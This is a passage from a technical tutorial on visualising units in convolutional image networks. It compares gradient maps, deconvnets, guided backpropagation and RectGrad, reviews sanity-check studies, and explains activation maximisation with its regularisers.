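| Pooled value | x | R | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture | | | (1, −1, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 1, 1, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) |

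All three pictures include the fall in brightness that excites the unit. The deconvnet picture also includes the pattern of a1, which was inactive. Guided backpropagation leaves a1 out, so its picture contains only the pattern that raised the activation.

But guided backpropagation also leaves out b1, the rising edge on the left, which was active and lowered the activation by 2. The gradient map shows this suppression as (1, −1) in the first two pixels. For the second pixel, the gradient is −1, deconvolution gives 1, and guided backpropagation gives 0, which implies that the pixel has no effect. Only the gradient is right, because making that pixel slightly brighter lowers the activation.

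In deeper networks, guided backpropagation can also remove the signal from pixels that excite a unit. Suppose a pixel p feeds a unit h = max(p, 0), which suppresses a second unit, u = max(5 − h, 0). That unit suppresses the one we are studying, y = 6 − u. Raising p from 2 to 3 lowers u from 3 to 2 and raises y from 3 to 4, so the gradient of y with respect to p is 1. Guided backpropagation gives 0 because the gradient arriving at u is negative and the method sets it to zero there.

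*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes this restriction in terms of paths. A pixel stands out as positive evidence only if some path connects it to the unit through active ReLUs, with a positive derivative at every step. A pixel can still receive a negative value, as the fourth pixel does in the small network, because no ReLU lies between the first layer's filters and the image.

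Implementations differ in which ReLUs they modify. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried modifying every ReLU and modifying only those in the convolutional layers. The choice can affect results for class scores and fully connected neurons, but not for a unit in a convolutional layer of an ordinary network, because every ReLU below such a unit is in a convolutional layer.

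### Guided backpropagation without max pooling

Springenberg and colleagues developed the method for their all-convolutional ImageNet network, which has no switches. They reasoned that the record of which ReLUs were active could replace the switches, since it also depends on the photograph.

They chose units from the sixth and ninth of the network's 12 convolutional layers, found the ten ImageNet patches that activated each unit most strongly, and applied guided backpropagation to each patch. The network's kernel sizes and strides give receptive fields 67 pixels wide in the sixth layer and 131 in the ninth. This produces ten pictures per unit, which a viewer can compare to look for a recurring pattern.

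The deconvnet uses switches from max-pooling layers, so to compare it with guided backpropagation, Springenberg et al. replaced the strides in their trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling. They then visualised the strongest activation in the last convolutional layer and the strongest class score, using ordinary backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. They report a striking difference in image quality. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

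This was not quite a fair test of the deconvnet, because the network had not learned its weights with max pooling. A layer with a stride of 2 computes one response where the altered network computes four and keeps the largest, so the later layers received larger values than during training. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and used CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet trained with max pooling, as a control. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet, here for the strongest class score in each of four photographs.

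All of these comparisons were by eye. Springenberg and colleagues describe the pictures as sharper, cleaner and more accurate, but published no measurements of these qualities. We can see whether a picture is sharp by looking at it, but we would have to know what activated the unit to judge whether the picture is accurate.

Grün and colleagues also found guided backpropagation the sharpest of the methods they applied to two photographs with VGG-16. They compared four networks and noticed that those with lower error rates gave more sharply focused pictures. Two photographs are weak evidence for this, and the networks differed in many ways besides accuracy. AlexNet, for instance, has a first-layer stride of 4, which could affect the fine detail.

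Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but that it was prone to failure, especially when the background was uniform. The method is still used outside photography. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

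### From signed numbers to a picture

Each of these methods produces a positive or negative number for each colour channel of each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* takes the absolute value of each number and keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel, which gives a greyscale image.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. In the small network, the gradient map becomes (1, 1, 2, 2, 0) and the deconvnet picture becomes (0, 1, 1, 2, 0). The second pixel is now 1 in both, which hides the methods' disagreement about whether brightening it raises or lowers the unit's activation. The falling edge appears as two equally bright pixels, and a rising edge would look the same.

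Smilkov and colleagues found that the absolute values of gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign, although both are evidence for a ball. Signs are more useful for MNIST's handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

If we keep the signs and rescale the gradient map so that its smallest value becomes 0 (black) and its largest becomes 1 (white), (1, −1, 2, −2, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 1, 0, 0.5). The fifth pixel, with a gradient of 0, is mid-grey, while the fourth, one of the two most influential, is black. *A matter of attitude* (2023) warns that a viewer may take such mid-grey pixels to be important. It proposes separate maps for the pixels that raise the score when brightened and those that raise it when darkened. Another option is a two-colour scale, which *Sanity Checks for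 Saliency Maps* (2018) uses alongside absolute values.

The way we combine the three colours also changes the picture. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −1 and −2 for red, green and blue, and another has 1, 1 and 1. If we take the largest absolute value, the first pixel is three times as bright as the second. If we add the gradients instead, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3. The sum shows only the effect of brightness, so it hides a strong sensitivity to colour. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the colours and tested ten ways. They reported the best result for each method, so their scores depend partly on a choice that requires knowing the correct answers.

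A few extreme pixels can make the rest of a map look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map.

Some programs also multiply the map by the image. For the small network's gradient map this gives (0, −2, 6, −2, 0), which adds up to the activation of 2. The first pixel gets a value of 0 because it is black, although brightening it from 0 to 1 would raise the activation to 3. Multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into a map that has none, so the picture looks sharper but contains no more information about the unit.

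### Nonlinearities other than ReLU

Backpropagation works with any nonlinearity that has a derivative, but deconvolution and guided backpropagation were designed for ReLUs. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied guided backpropagation to networks that answer questions about images. The part that processed the question had no ReLUs, so the method gave the ordinary gradient there.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) explains that the function's derivative never reaches zero, so an inactive unit still passes on some of the signal. With a slope of 0.1 in the small network, the activation for (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) is still 2, but the gradient map becomes (1, −0.9, 1.9, −1.9, −0.1), where the inactive detectors a1 and b2 appear faintly.

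Smooth nonlinearities cause a different problem. The SiLU multiplies its input z by a gate, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its derivative has two parts:

σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)).

The second part appears because changing z also changes the gate. At z = 2 the derivative is 0.88 + 0.21 = 1.09, and at z = −2 it is 0.12 − 0.21 = −0.09. The signal therefore changes sign as it passes through the unit at z = −2, and it is no longer clear what calling that unit inactive would mean.

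Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose multiplying the signal by the gate alone. At z = 2, this gives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which is the SiLU's output, whereas the full derivative gives 1.09 × 2 = 2.18. For a ReLU the gate is 1 or 0, so their rule matches the gradient. For ReLUs they soften the gate during the backward pass, so that a unit with an input of −0.1 passes about 43% of the signal and one with −1 passes about 5%.

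This method is nearly the opposite of guided backpropagation, since it lets more of the signal through, including negative values. On two ReLU networks, it improved on the gradient in 33 of 40 numerical comparisons. Those comparisons used class scores, and Satkiewicz and colleagues leave hidden units to future work.

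## How much of the picture comes from the unit

A deconvnet or guided-backpropagation picture depends on both the unit and the photograph. The unit determines where the backward pass starts and which weights the signal passes through first, while the photograph determines the switches and, in guided backpropagation, which ReLUs let the signal through. We can test how much the unit matters by keeping the photograph fixed and changing the unit.

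In the small network, this changes the picture a great deal. Suppose we add two more top units, which read the same four pooled values (a1, a2, b1, b2) with different weights. For the input (0, 2, 3, 1, 0), guided backpropagation gives these pictures:

| Top unit | Weights | Activation | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2, −1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) |
| Unit P | (−1, −1, 2, 1) | 2 | (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0) |
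| Unit Q | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |

Only a2 and b1 are active for this input, so every picture is a mixture of one falling edge and one rising edge. The photograph determines which edges can appear, and the unit's weights set their proportions. But a deep unit in a real network receives input from thousands of active lower units, and with so many mixed together, the differences between the pictures for different units may average out.

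### One photograph, several starting points

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much of the picture comes from the unit, using AlexNet. They ran a photograph of a house through the network and kept its pooling switches and its record of active ReLUs fixed. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random non-negative mixture of all the units. They did this at the last pooling layer and at the class scores, using gradient maps, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation (which they call DeSaliNet).

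The pictures barely differed, and those from the class scores differed least. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that all three methods describe individual units poorly, especially deep ones. But they compared the pictures by eye, and someone comparing outlines could easily miss differences in sign or strength.

The pictures from the pooling layer covered less of the photograph than those from the class scores because the pooling layer's units have smaller receptive fields. The pictures still faded towards the edges of the receptive field when Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the filters with random ones.

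To measure how much the stored information reveals about a photograph, the researchers trained a second network to rebuild photographs from a layer's activations plus that information. With both the switches and the ReLU record, the second network's error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the ReLU record alone. The switches therefore carry more information about the photograph than the ReLU record does. But they contribute less to the picture's sharpness than the backward ReLU, which blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation still drew recognisable edges when the researchers ignored the switches and put each value at the centre of its pooling region, but the edges were lost without the backward ReLU.

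Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this with a property of the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If we replace the amplitudes with random numbers but keep the phases, the outlines of the original image remain visible. Similarly, the switches and the ReLU record store where lower units responded and with which sign, but not how strongly.

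Some of the pictures contain information about what the network detected in the photograph. The researchers used them to outline the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs and compared the outlines with hand-drawn ones. With AlexNet, the average intersection over union was 57% for gradient maps, 56% for guided backpropagation and 48% for the deconvnet. Using the same fixed blob for every photograph scored 46%. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation therefore pick out the foreground object, but they seem to do so whichever unit the backward pass starts from.

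### Why guided backpropagation can return the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that guided backpropagation can reproduce a photograph even in a network that has learned nothing. Their simplest network has a single convolutional layer with many random filters, a ReLU, and class scores with random weights. The argument follows one image patch y:

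1. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired on y. It multiplies each by its weight to the chosen class score, after setting negative weights to zero.
2. A filter w fires only if w·y is positive, so every filter in the sum points partly along y. At right angles to y, its weights are as likely to point one way as the other.
3. Over many filters, the parts at right angles cancel and the parts along y remain.
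4. The multipliers are never negative, so the parts along y cannot cancel one another.
5. Each patch therefore comes back as a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to an approximate copy of the photograph.

Four filters show the effect: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). On the patch (1, 0), only (1, 1) and (1, −1) fire, which sum to (2, 0). On the patch (0, 1), only (1, 1) and (−1, 1) fire, which sum to (0, 2). If the filters that fire have equal positive multipliers, their weighted sum is a positive multiple of the patch in both cases.

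The gradient keeps negative multipliers. If the multipliers for the patch (1, 0) are 1 and −1, the result is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is at right angles to the patch. The deconvnet ignores which filters fired, so with equal multipliers it adds up all four filters and gets (0, 0). Nie and colleagues prove that, with many random filters, both methods produce approximately Gaussian noise.

The recovery is only approximate even in theory. If the random weights have standard deviation c, each filter contributes on average

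(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the norm of the patch. Dividing by the norm means that a faint patch comes back as strongly as one with high contrast. To get an exact copy of the photograph, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same norm and ignore the borders of the image.

Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. After a ReLU, the largest value in a pooling region is positive unless the filter fired nowhere in it. If a filter fires independently with probability one half at each of four positions, the largest value is positive in 15 cases out of 16, and the switch then sends the signal to a position where the filter fired. The switches therefore supply most of the information that the deconvnet would otherwise ignore. This fits Springenberg and colleagues' experiments, in which the deconvnet failed without switches. The match with guided backpropagation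 is imperfect because other positions where the filter fired receive no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that such mismatches cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

The cancellation needs many filters relative to the number of weights in each. They estimate that roughly 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiment, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels already gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. A fully connected neuron that takes the same photograph as input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights, and 4,096 such neurons produced only noise.

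### Changing the class score in VGG-16

The theorems assume random weights, so they do not apply directly to a trained network. Nie and colleagues therefore ran the tabby cat through a trained VGG-16 and started the backward pass from the highest class score, then from several others. The gradient map changed greatly from one score to another, while the deconvnet and guided-backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

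The comparison was repeated on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, two class scores were chosen at random, and the Euclidean distance was computed between the pictures each method produced for the two scores. The average distance was much larger for gradient maps than for the other two methods.

The large distances between gradient maps show that the map depends on the chosen score, but not that it indicates what the score responds to. The distances were also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the class scores have no meaning, and two unrelated noise patterns are far apart too.

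A test with an altered photograph has a similar weakness. Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures hardly changed. But gradients can also jump after tiny changes that don't alter the class, as they did in the SmoothGrad experiments.

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that gradient maps were as insensitive to the choice of unit as the other pictures. The two groups may disagree because they compared the maps in different ways. A gradient map can highlight the same object for two class scores while its pixel values change completely, and a distance between pixel values would reflect that change.

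Training affects guided backpropagation mainly through the convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a given layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the picture. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. They describe the result as partial image recovery, in which the trained filters determine which patches of the photograph remain, and those patches are much the same for every class.

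### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether pictures depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the class scores down to the first layer, and compared the pictures at each stage with those from the trained network. The gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation picture did not, even when every weight was random. It also stayed almost the same when they randomised one layer at a time.

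This result is somewhat stronger than the one for VGG-16, where trained convolutional layers visibly removed background. The networks and comparisons differ, so "no change" may not hold everywhere. Such pictures can still be very misleading, as a medical example shows. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. For the one X-ray they used, the pictures from the trained network and from a copy with random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

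They also trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The guided-backpropagation pictures changed somewhat, but most of the digit still stood out, and a viewer could have taken them for sensible explanations.

Pictures from random networks often resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues explain why with a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In an even region, the same positions are active for neighbouring pixels, so their gradients are equal. At an edge the set of active positions changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the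 filter is random.

### Signals that become alike on the way down

The choice of unit can also matter so little because of the layers between the unit and the pixels. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) analysed eight methods that modify the backward pass, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. Seven of them produced pictures that did not depend on the weights in the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input.

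One way to test whether the backward signal still depends on its starting value is to start the backward pass with different random signals and compare them at each lower layer using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two signals point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity approaches 1, the starting values can no longer be told apart from the signals.

We can calculate how quickly this would happen in an idealised deconvnet with very wide layers and independent random weights. If two signals have similarity s, then after one layer of weights and one backward ReLU their similarity is

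(√(1 − s²) + s·(π − arccos s)) / π.

Two signals that start at right angles become steadily more alike:

| Layers passed | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

Two vectors with no negative entries can never point in opposite directions, and each further layer makes them more similar. Without the backward ReLU, their expected similarity would stay near 0. Trained weights are not independent, so a real network will give different figures, but the calculation suggests that pictures of shallow units should retain more information about the unit than pictures of deeper units.

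Two visualisations can look more alike than the backward signals that produced them. In guided backpropagation, each filter that fired partly matches the image patch, so two quite different mixtures of these filters can both resemble the patch.

### RectGrad

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, offer RectGrad as a repair. At each ReLU, they multiply the lower unit's activation a by the signal R from above, and pass the signal down only if

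a · R > τ.

The threshold τ is a percentile of these products, recalculated for every layer. The final step multiplies the map by the image and sets negative values to zero. With τ = 0, the result is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image.

For the original top unit of the small network, the products for a1, a2, b1 and b2 are 0, 4, −2 and 0, which are exactly their contributions to the activation. A threshold of 1 keeps only a2 and gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 0). The final multiplication and rectification turn this into (0, 0, 6, 0, 0). The picture comes from the right detector but is missing the dark half of the edge.

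Kim and colleagues found that thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles produced similar pictures, probably because most activations are zero. These pictures looked like guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. For their main comparisons they used the 98th percentile, which keeps only the largest products.

Kim and colleagues argue that RectGrad escapes the theorems of Nie and colleagues because its products do not follow a Gaussian distribution and its threshold varies between layers. This shows only that the proof does not cover RectGrad, which could still behave the same way for other reasons. Kim and colleagues also report that its pictures changed when a slightly altered photograph led the network to a different class. However, the repair seems incomplete, because RectGrad is among the seven methods whose pictures Sixt and colleagues found to be independent of the later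 layers, and their slides list it among those that fail when one resets the weights.

### Objections to the tests

Arras and colleagues accept randomisation as an auxiliary check but object that it does not measure how well a method explains a real prediction. The test compares maps from the trained network with maps from a randomised one that nobody intends to use. A method could pass because its maps change with the weights, even if those maps are wrong about both networks.

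The objection is less effective at defending a method that fails the randomisation test. If a picture stays the same after every weight has changed, we cannot use it to find out what those weights had learned. Partial randomisation is harder to interpret because the lower layers still respond to the same edges and parts.

They also argue that pictures for different classes may look alike for good reason. A network trained on ImageNet detects all the important features in a photograph, whichever class they favour, and only the output layer turns them into separate class scores. Two scores can therefore depend on much the same regions of the photograph. This argument is reasonable for class scores but weaker for hidden units. If one unit responds to dog faces and another to text, a method that produces the same picture for both doesn't show how they differ.

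A more recent reply, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), argues that the pictures show the information in the input that the network used for its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. It also points out that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. A picture can be useful in this way without describing any particular unit. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a sanity-check failure.

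### What carries over to hidden units

The theorems of Nie and colleagues concern class scores, but the averaging argument also works for a hidden unit that receives input from many lower units through random weights. How far it applies depends on the layer. A first-layer unit has no lower units to average over, so its picture is its own filter for any photograph. A second-layer unit's picture mixes the first-layer filters that fired within a small region. In higher layers, the mixtures are larger and the signal passes through more backward ReLUs.

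Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights of two trained neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found the histograms very similar, and inferred that the neurons' pictures would be almost the same. But a histogram shows how often each weight occurs, not which input it belongs to. In the small network, the original top unit and unit P have the same four weights in a different order, and their pictures have no nonzero pixels in common. The inference may hold when thousands of inputs average out, but the histograms alone don't establish it.

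A hidden unit's picture also carries some information that has little to do with the backward pass. The picture stays within the unit's receptive field, so it excludes pixels that could not have affected the activation. The photograph is usually one that the unit responded to strongly and, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, such a photograph already represents the unit before any projection. Nine projections may all show keyboards simply because the nine photographs all contain keyboards. That is evidence about the unit, but it comes from ranking the photographs by activation, and the cropped patches would provide it too.

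To separate the two sources, we can project the same patch from other units:

1. Take one of the unit's top patches and store its switches and record of active ReLUs.
2. Project the patch from the unit with a starting signal of 1.
3. Do the same from other units of the same layer, at the same position. They have the same receptive field, so its size cannot cause a difference.
4. Compare the pictures by cosine similarity, and repeat for the unit's other top patches.

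In the small network, the original unit's picture has a similarity of 0 with unit P's picture and 0.71 with unit Q's. If the similarity were close to 1 for nearly all the other units in a layer, the picture would mostly come from the photograph. The part specific to the unit is what remains after scaling all the pictures to the same norm and subtracting the average of the other units' pictures.

The comparison should keep the signs of the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image. When they compared absolute values, the maps still looked much like the originals after randomisation. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

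Some of the chosen units should respond to the patch but have quite different top images, because two units that both detect dog faces ought to give similar pictures.

This control would help with Zeiler and Fergus's grass unit, whose nine projections showed the grass behind various objects. If other fifth-layer units' projections for the same nine patches also showed grass, the grass unit's projections would add little to the patches themselves. If theirs showed the foreground objects instead, the grass unit's projections would show something specific to that unit.

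Mahendran and Vedaldi note that activation maximisation avoids the problem differently. It starts from random noise instead of a chosen photograph, and the switches and active ReLUs change as the image changes.

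## Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation uses the gradient to change an image instead of displaying the gradient. It starts with random pixels and adjusts them a little at a time until the chosen unit responds strongly, while the network's weights stay fixed.

### The problem as posed in 2009

Erhan and colleagues introduced the method. Among all inputs with a given norm ρ, they looked for the one with the highest activation a(x):

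x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The search needs a limit of this kind because increasing an image's contrast usually increases the activation. In the small network of the first section, doubling every pixel doubles the top unit's activation, so the activation has no maximum without a limit.

Here, "activation" means the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before the nonlinearity. After a ReLU, an inactive unit has an output and gradient of zero, so a search that started from an input where the unit was inactive could not move.

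For a first-layer unit the answer is a scaled copy of the filter. Deeper units have no such formula, so the program climbs step by step:

1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run it through the network and backpropagate from the unit to the pixels.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η·∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to the norm ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises.

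In the small network, we can start from (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) instead of noise. The gradient there is (1, −1, 2, −2, 0), so a step size of 0.1 gives (0.1, 1.9, 3.2, 0.8, 0), and the activation rises from 2 to 3.0. The step also raises the norm from 3.74 to 3.81. Rescaling the image to its original norm lowers the activation to 2.95.

With many small steps, the search settles near (0.3, 1.3, 2.2, −1.9, −1.9), where the activation is about 7.3. No small change that keeps the norm the same increases the activation. But the image (1.5, 0, 0, 1.5, −3.1) has the same norm and gives an activation of about 9.2. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, and which one it finds depends on the starting image.

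Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters using deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, neither of which is convolutional. The layers of a stacked denoising autoencoder learn to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. They trained both kinds of network on 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 100,000 natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They set ρ to the average norm of the training images.

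For each unit, Erhan et al. (2009) ran the search from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for third-layer units, and the final activations were close together. This surprised them because a function with so many nonlinearities could easily have many separate peaks. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced patterns that looked like malformed digits, and some trained on natural image patches produced corners.

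They also showed each unit's pattern to the other units. After correcting for units that respond to almost everything, they found that each pattern mainly excited the unit it came from. This is better evidence than how the pictures look, because a method that produced generic strokes would have failed this test.

When the patches were enlarged modestly to 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer converged to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches were simple, though they thought it might work better on larger images with convolutional networks. An input to Yosinski and colleagues' version of AlexNet has 154,587 pixel values, compared with 400 in a 20 by 20 patch.

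### One position or a whole channel

A convolutional unit has a map of activations, so we have to decide which of them to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes maximising the activation at one position from maximising that of the whole channel, and uses the second for most of its pictures.

If we maximise a single entry of a feature map, pixels outside its receptive field have zero gradient and keep their starting values, so only a patch the size of the receptive field changes. If we maximise the sum over the map, the pattern can appear anywhere, and every extra copy adds to the total.

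The small network's filter a, which detects a fall in brightness, shows how much this changes the picture. Here, the pixels can range from 0 to 3.

| What we maximise | Best value | A row that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Response at the first position | 3 | (3, 0, then anything) |
| Sum of all four responses after a ReLU | 6 | (3, 0, 3, 0, 0) |
| Sum of all four responses before a ReLU | 3 | (3, then anything, then 0) |

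The filter detects a single falling edge, but maximising the sum of its outputs after the ReLU produces an image of stripes. Without the ReLU, the rises cancel the falls and the sum reduces to the first pixel minus the last, so the image shows almost nothing about the filter.

A channel objective tends to produce tiling whatever the unit responds to, so repetition in a channel picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to repetition. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) found honeycombs, grids and spirals when they visualised channels in the middle layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier. They suggest that tiling may help the network tolerate changes of pose and scale, which is possible, but the channel objective could also have produced these patterns.

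For an output unit, the search can similarly maximise either the class score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* maximises the score, because the search can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. In its experiments, maximising the probability also produced less clear images.

### Why the plain method produces noise

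In a deep image classifier, the search described so far usually produces fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but looks meaningless to a person. This is partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the gradient averages 0.01 in size over the 154,587 values of an image. Moving every value by 0.1 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by about 155, provided the network stays roughly linear over that distance. A change of 0.1 is invisible on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Yosinski and colleagues cite this locally linear behaviour to explain why so many unnatural images cause extreme activations. Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies them, rely on the same weakness.

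This explains why a meaningless image can excite a unit, but not why the noise is so fine-grained. *Feature Visualization* attributes much of the fine grain to strides and pooling. If a filter 3 pixels wide moves 2 pixels at a time, it covers every other pixel twice and the ones between once. The gradient then tends to alternate between larger and smaller values, and each step of the search adds this chequered pattern to the image.

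Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another explanation. First-layer filters with broad stripes had an average activation about 17 times as high as those with fine stripes. To use both, a second-layer unit may need weights about 17 times as large for the fine filters. The two kinds of filter would then contribute equally on ordinary photographs. But the backward pass multiplies the signal by those weights, so a small change in fine detail would raise the activation far more than an equal change in a broad pattern.

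Training also did nothing to make the network respond sensibly to such images, because photographs contain little energy at high spatial frequencies. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) describes classifiers as essentially unspecified outside the natural images they were trained on. That paper and nearly all later work on the method use a regulariser to keep the search close to natural images.

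### Penalties, blurring and clipping

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* replaces the fixed norm with a penalty on the squared norm. For a class score S and an image I, it maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from an image of zeros, which stands for the average photograph because the network subtracts that average from its input. The penalty shrinks every value in proportion to its size, so it mainly removes extreme values. It does nothing about speckle as such, since shuffling the pixels of an image leaves the norm unchanged. The published pictures show class scores rather than hidden units, and each combines several views or parts of the object.

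Yosinski and colleagues apply an operator r after each step instead of subtracting a penalty:

x ← r(x + η·∂a/∂x).

They use four such operators, each aimed at a different fault.

| Operator | What r does | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Multiplies every pixel by 1 − θ | Extreme values |
| Blur | Convolves the image with a small Gaussian | Fine patterns |
| Clipping by norm | Sets a pixel to zero if its norm over the three colours is below a chosen percentile | Faint patterns away from the main object |
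| Clipping by contribution | Sets a pixel to zero if its estimated effect on the activation is below a chosen percentile | Pixels that hardly matter to the unit |

Decay has nearly the same effect as the squared-norm penalty, because the gradient of that penalty is also proportional to the image. Blur removes fine detail more strongly than coarse detail. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, it turns stripes one pixel wide into uniform grey, while stripes two pixels wide keep half their contrast. It also softens real edges. To save time, the program can apply a larger blur every few steps, since several small blurs add up to one large one.

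Computing each pixel's contribution exactly would take a separate forward pass with that pixel set to zero, or 51,529 passes in all. Yosinski and colleagues therefore estimate the contribution by multiplying the pixel's value in each colour channel by its gradient, adding up the three results and taking the absolute value. This estimate can be poor. For the input (0, 2, 3, 1, 0) to the small network, the second pixel has a value of 2 and a gradient of −1, so setting it to zero should raise the activation by 2. Instead, the activation falls from 2 to 1, because a different rise in brightness now suppresses the unit.

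The operators worked better together than separately. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by inspecting the pictures. Their favourite, which used a decay of only 0.0001, a blur one pixel wide every four steps, and no clipping, produced mostly broad shapes. Another used a decay of 0.3 without any blur and produced fine detail. They suggest looking at the pictures from all four combinations together, and report that a viewer can then guess the class of nearly every output unit. Their pictures of hidden units show edges and corners in the lower layers and eyes, wheels and bottles in the higher ones, but they picked these examples by hand.

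Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Their penalty, total variation, is proportional to

Σ [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2),

with the sum taken over all pixels x and colours. The exponent β decides what kind of smoothness the search prefers. If brightness falls by 3 in a single step, the cost is 3 for β = 1 and 9 for β = 2. If it falls by 1 in each of three steps, the cost is 3 in both cases. With β = 1, a sharp edge is as cheap as a gradual one, but when they reconstructed images from a layer's activations, isolated spikes appeared. They use β = 2, which removes the spikes and makes the image blurrier.

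They also limit each pixel's brightness with a hard maximum and a soft penalty that rises steeply for bright pixels. With the hard maximum alone, many pixels ended up at the limit.

Different penalties can favour different images for the same unit. If pixels range from 0 to 3, the top unit of the small network reaches its highest possible activation, 6, on both a single edge and a set of stripes. The table shows each image's score, which is its activation minus 0.1 times a penalty.

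| Image | Activation | Squared norm | Total variation (β = 2) | Score with squared norm | Score with total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | 27 | 9 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| (3, 0, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | 18 | 27 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Penalising the squared norm produces the stripes because they contain fewer bright pixels, and penalising total variation produces the single edge because it is smoother. The unit responds equally to both. Someone who saw only one of the pictures would think the unit responds more strongly to that pattern, when the difference came from the penalty.

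### Random transformations and Fourier coefficients

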